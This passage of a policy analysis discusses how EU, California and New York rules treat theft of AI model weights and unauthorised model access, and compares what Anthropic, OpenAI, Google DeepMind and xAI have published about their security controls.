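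The EU code explicitly counts copying a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it causes no injury. Its treatment of unauthorised use is less clear. The code requires a report when the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious breach. An intruder who used the model to attack a hospital could meet that test, but a group that got in and built simple websites probably would not, because the model did not cause the break-in.

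Even so, the AI Office might learn of such a case another way. Signatories must update their model report if they have good reason to think that something has materially undermined their argument that the risks are acceptable. The code gives near misses as one example. A developer that had justified releasing a model by pointing to its strict access controls would struggle to explain why two weeks of unauthorised access did not matter, although the developer is the first to assess whether it did.

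Most incident reports will stay confidential. California and New York exempt them from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. In its April bulletin on Claude Mythos, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center linked to the state's reporting channel but based its account of the unauthorised access on press reports and Anthropic's statement. Anthropic may still have filed a report, since the state could have kept it confidential.

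The same bulletin warned that vendor portals and preview environments are part of the risk when developers share highly capable models with partners. An intrusion into one of these may not meet California's legal definition of an incident. Developers could still share information about such intrusions voluntarily, and experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second by importance. Other laws may apply, including the US rule requiring listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors.

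### What developers publish about their own security

Developers had begun to publish accounts of their security before these laws applied, some in much more detail than others. Anthropic's May 2025 account of its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 mentioned more than 100 security controls. It described two-person authorisation for access to weights, a list of approved software for staff computers, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. Anthropic also acknowledged that these protections did not aim to stop every state operation against the company.

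In June 2024 OpenAI described the architecture of its research computers, including the cloud platform, the system for granting staff access, and network rules that block connections to unapproved destinations. It withheld the details of its detection systems. This is close to the division between design and settings recommended above. Naming the cloud platform probably did OpenAI little harm, because its use of Microsoft's cloud was already public.

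Google DeepMind's 2025 safety frameworks tied dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. This gives readers a clear standard but doesn't show that the company has met it. xAI's August 2025 framework claimed that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. A second leaked xAI key had become public a month earlier. That key gave access to running models but not, as far as anyone has reported, to their weights, so the leak doesn't disprove the claim, though readers had little other evidence by which to judge it.

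Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more details to examine, but Google DeepMind provided a better scale for assessing such details. None of the three companies disclosed in these accounts how many people could copy the weights. Readers could compare that number with RAND's suggested limit of 20 people at SL3.
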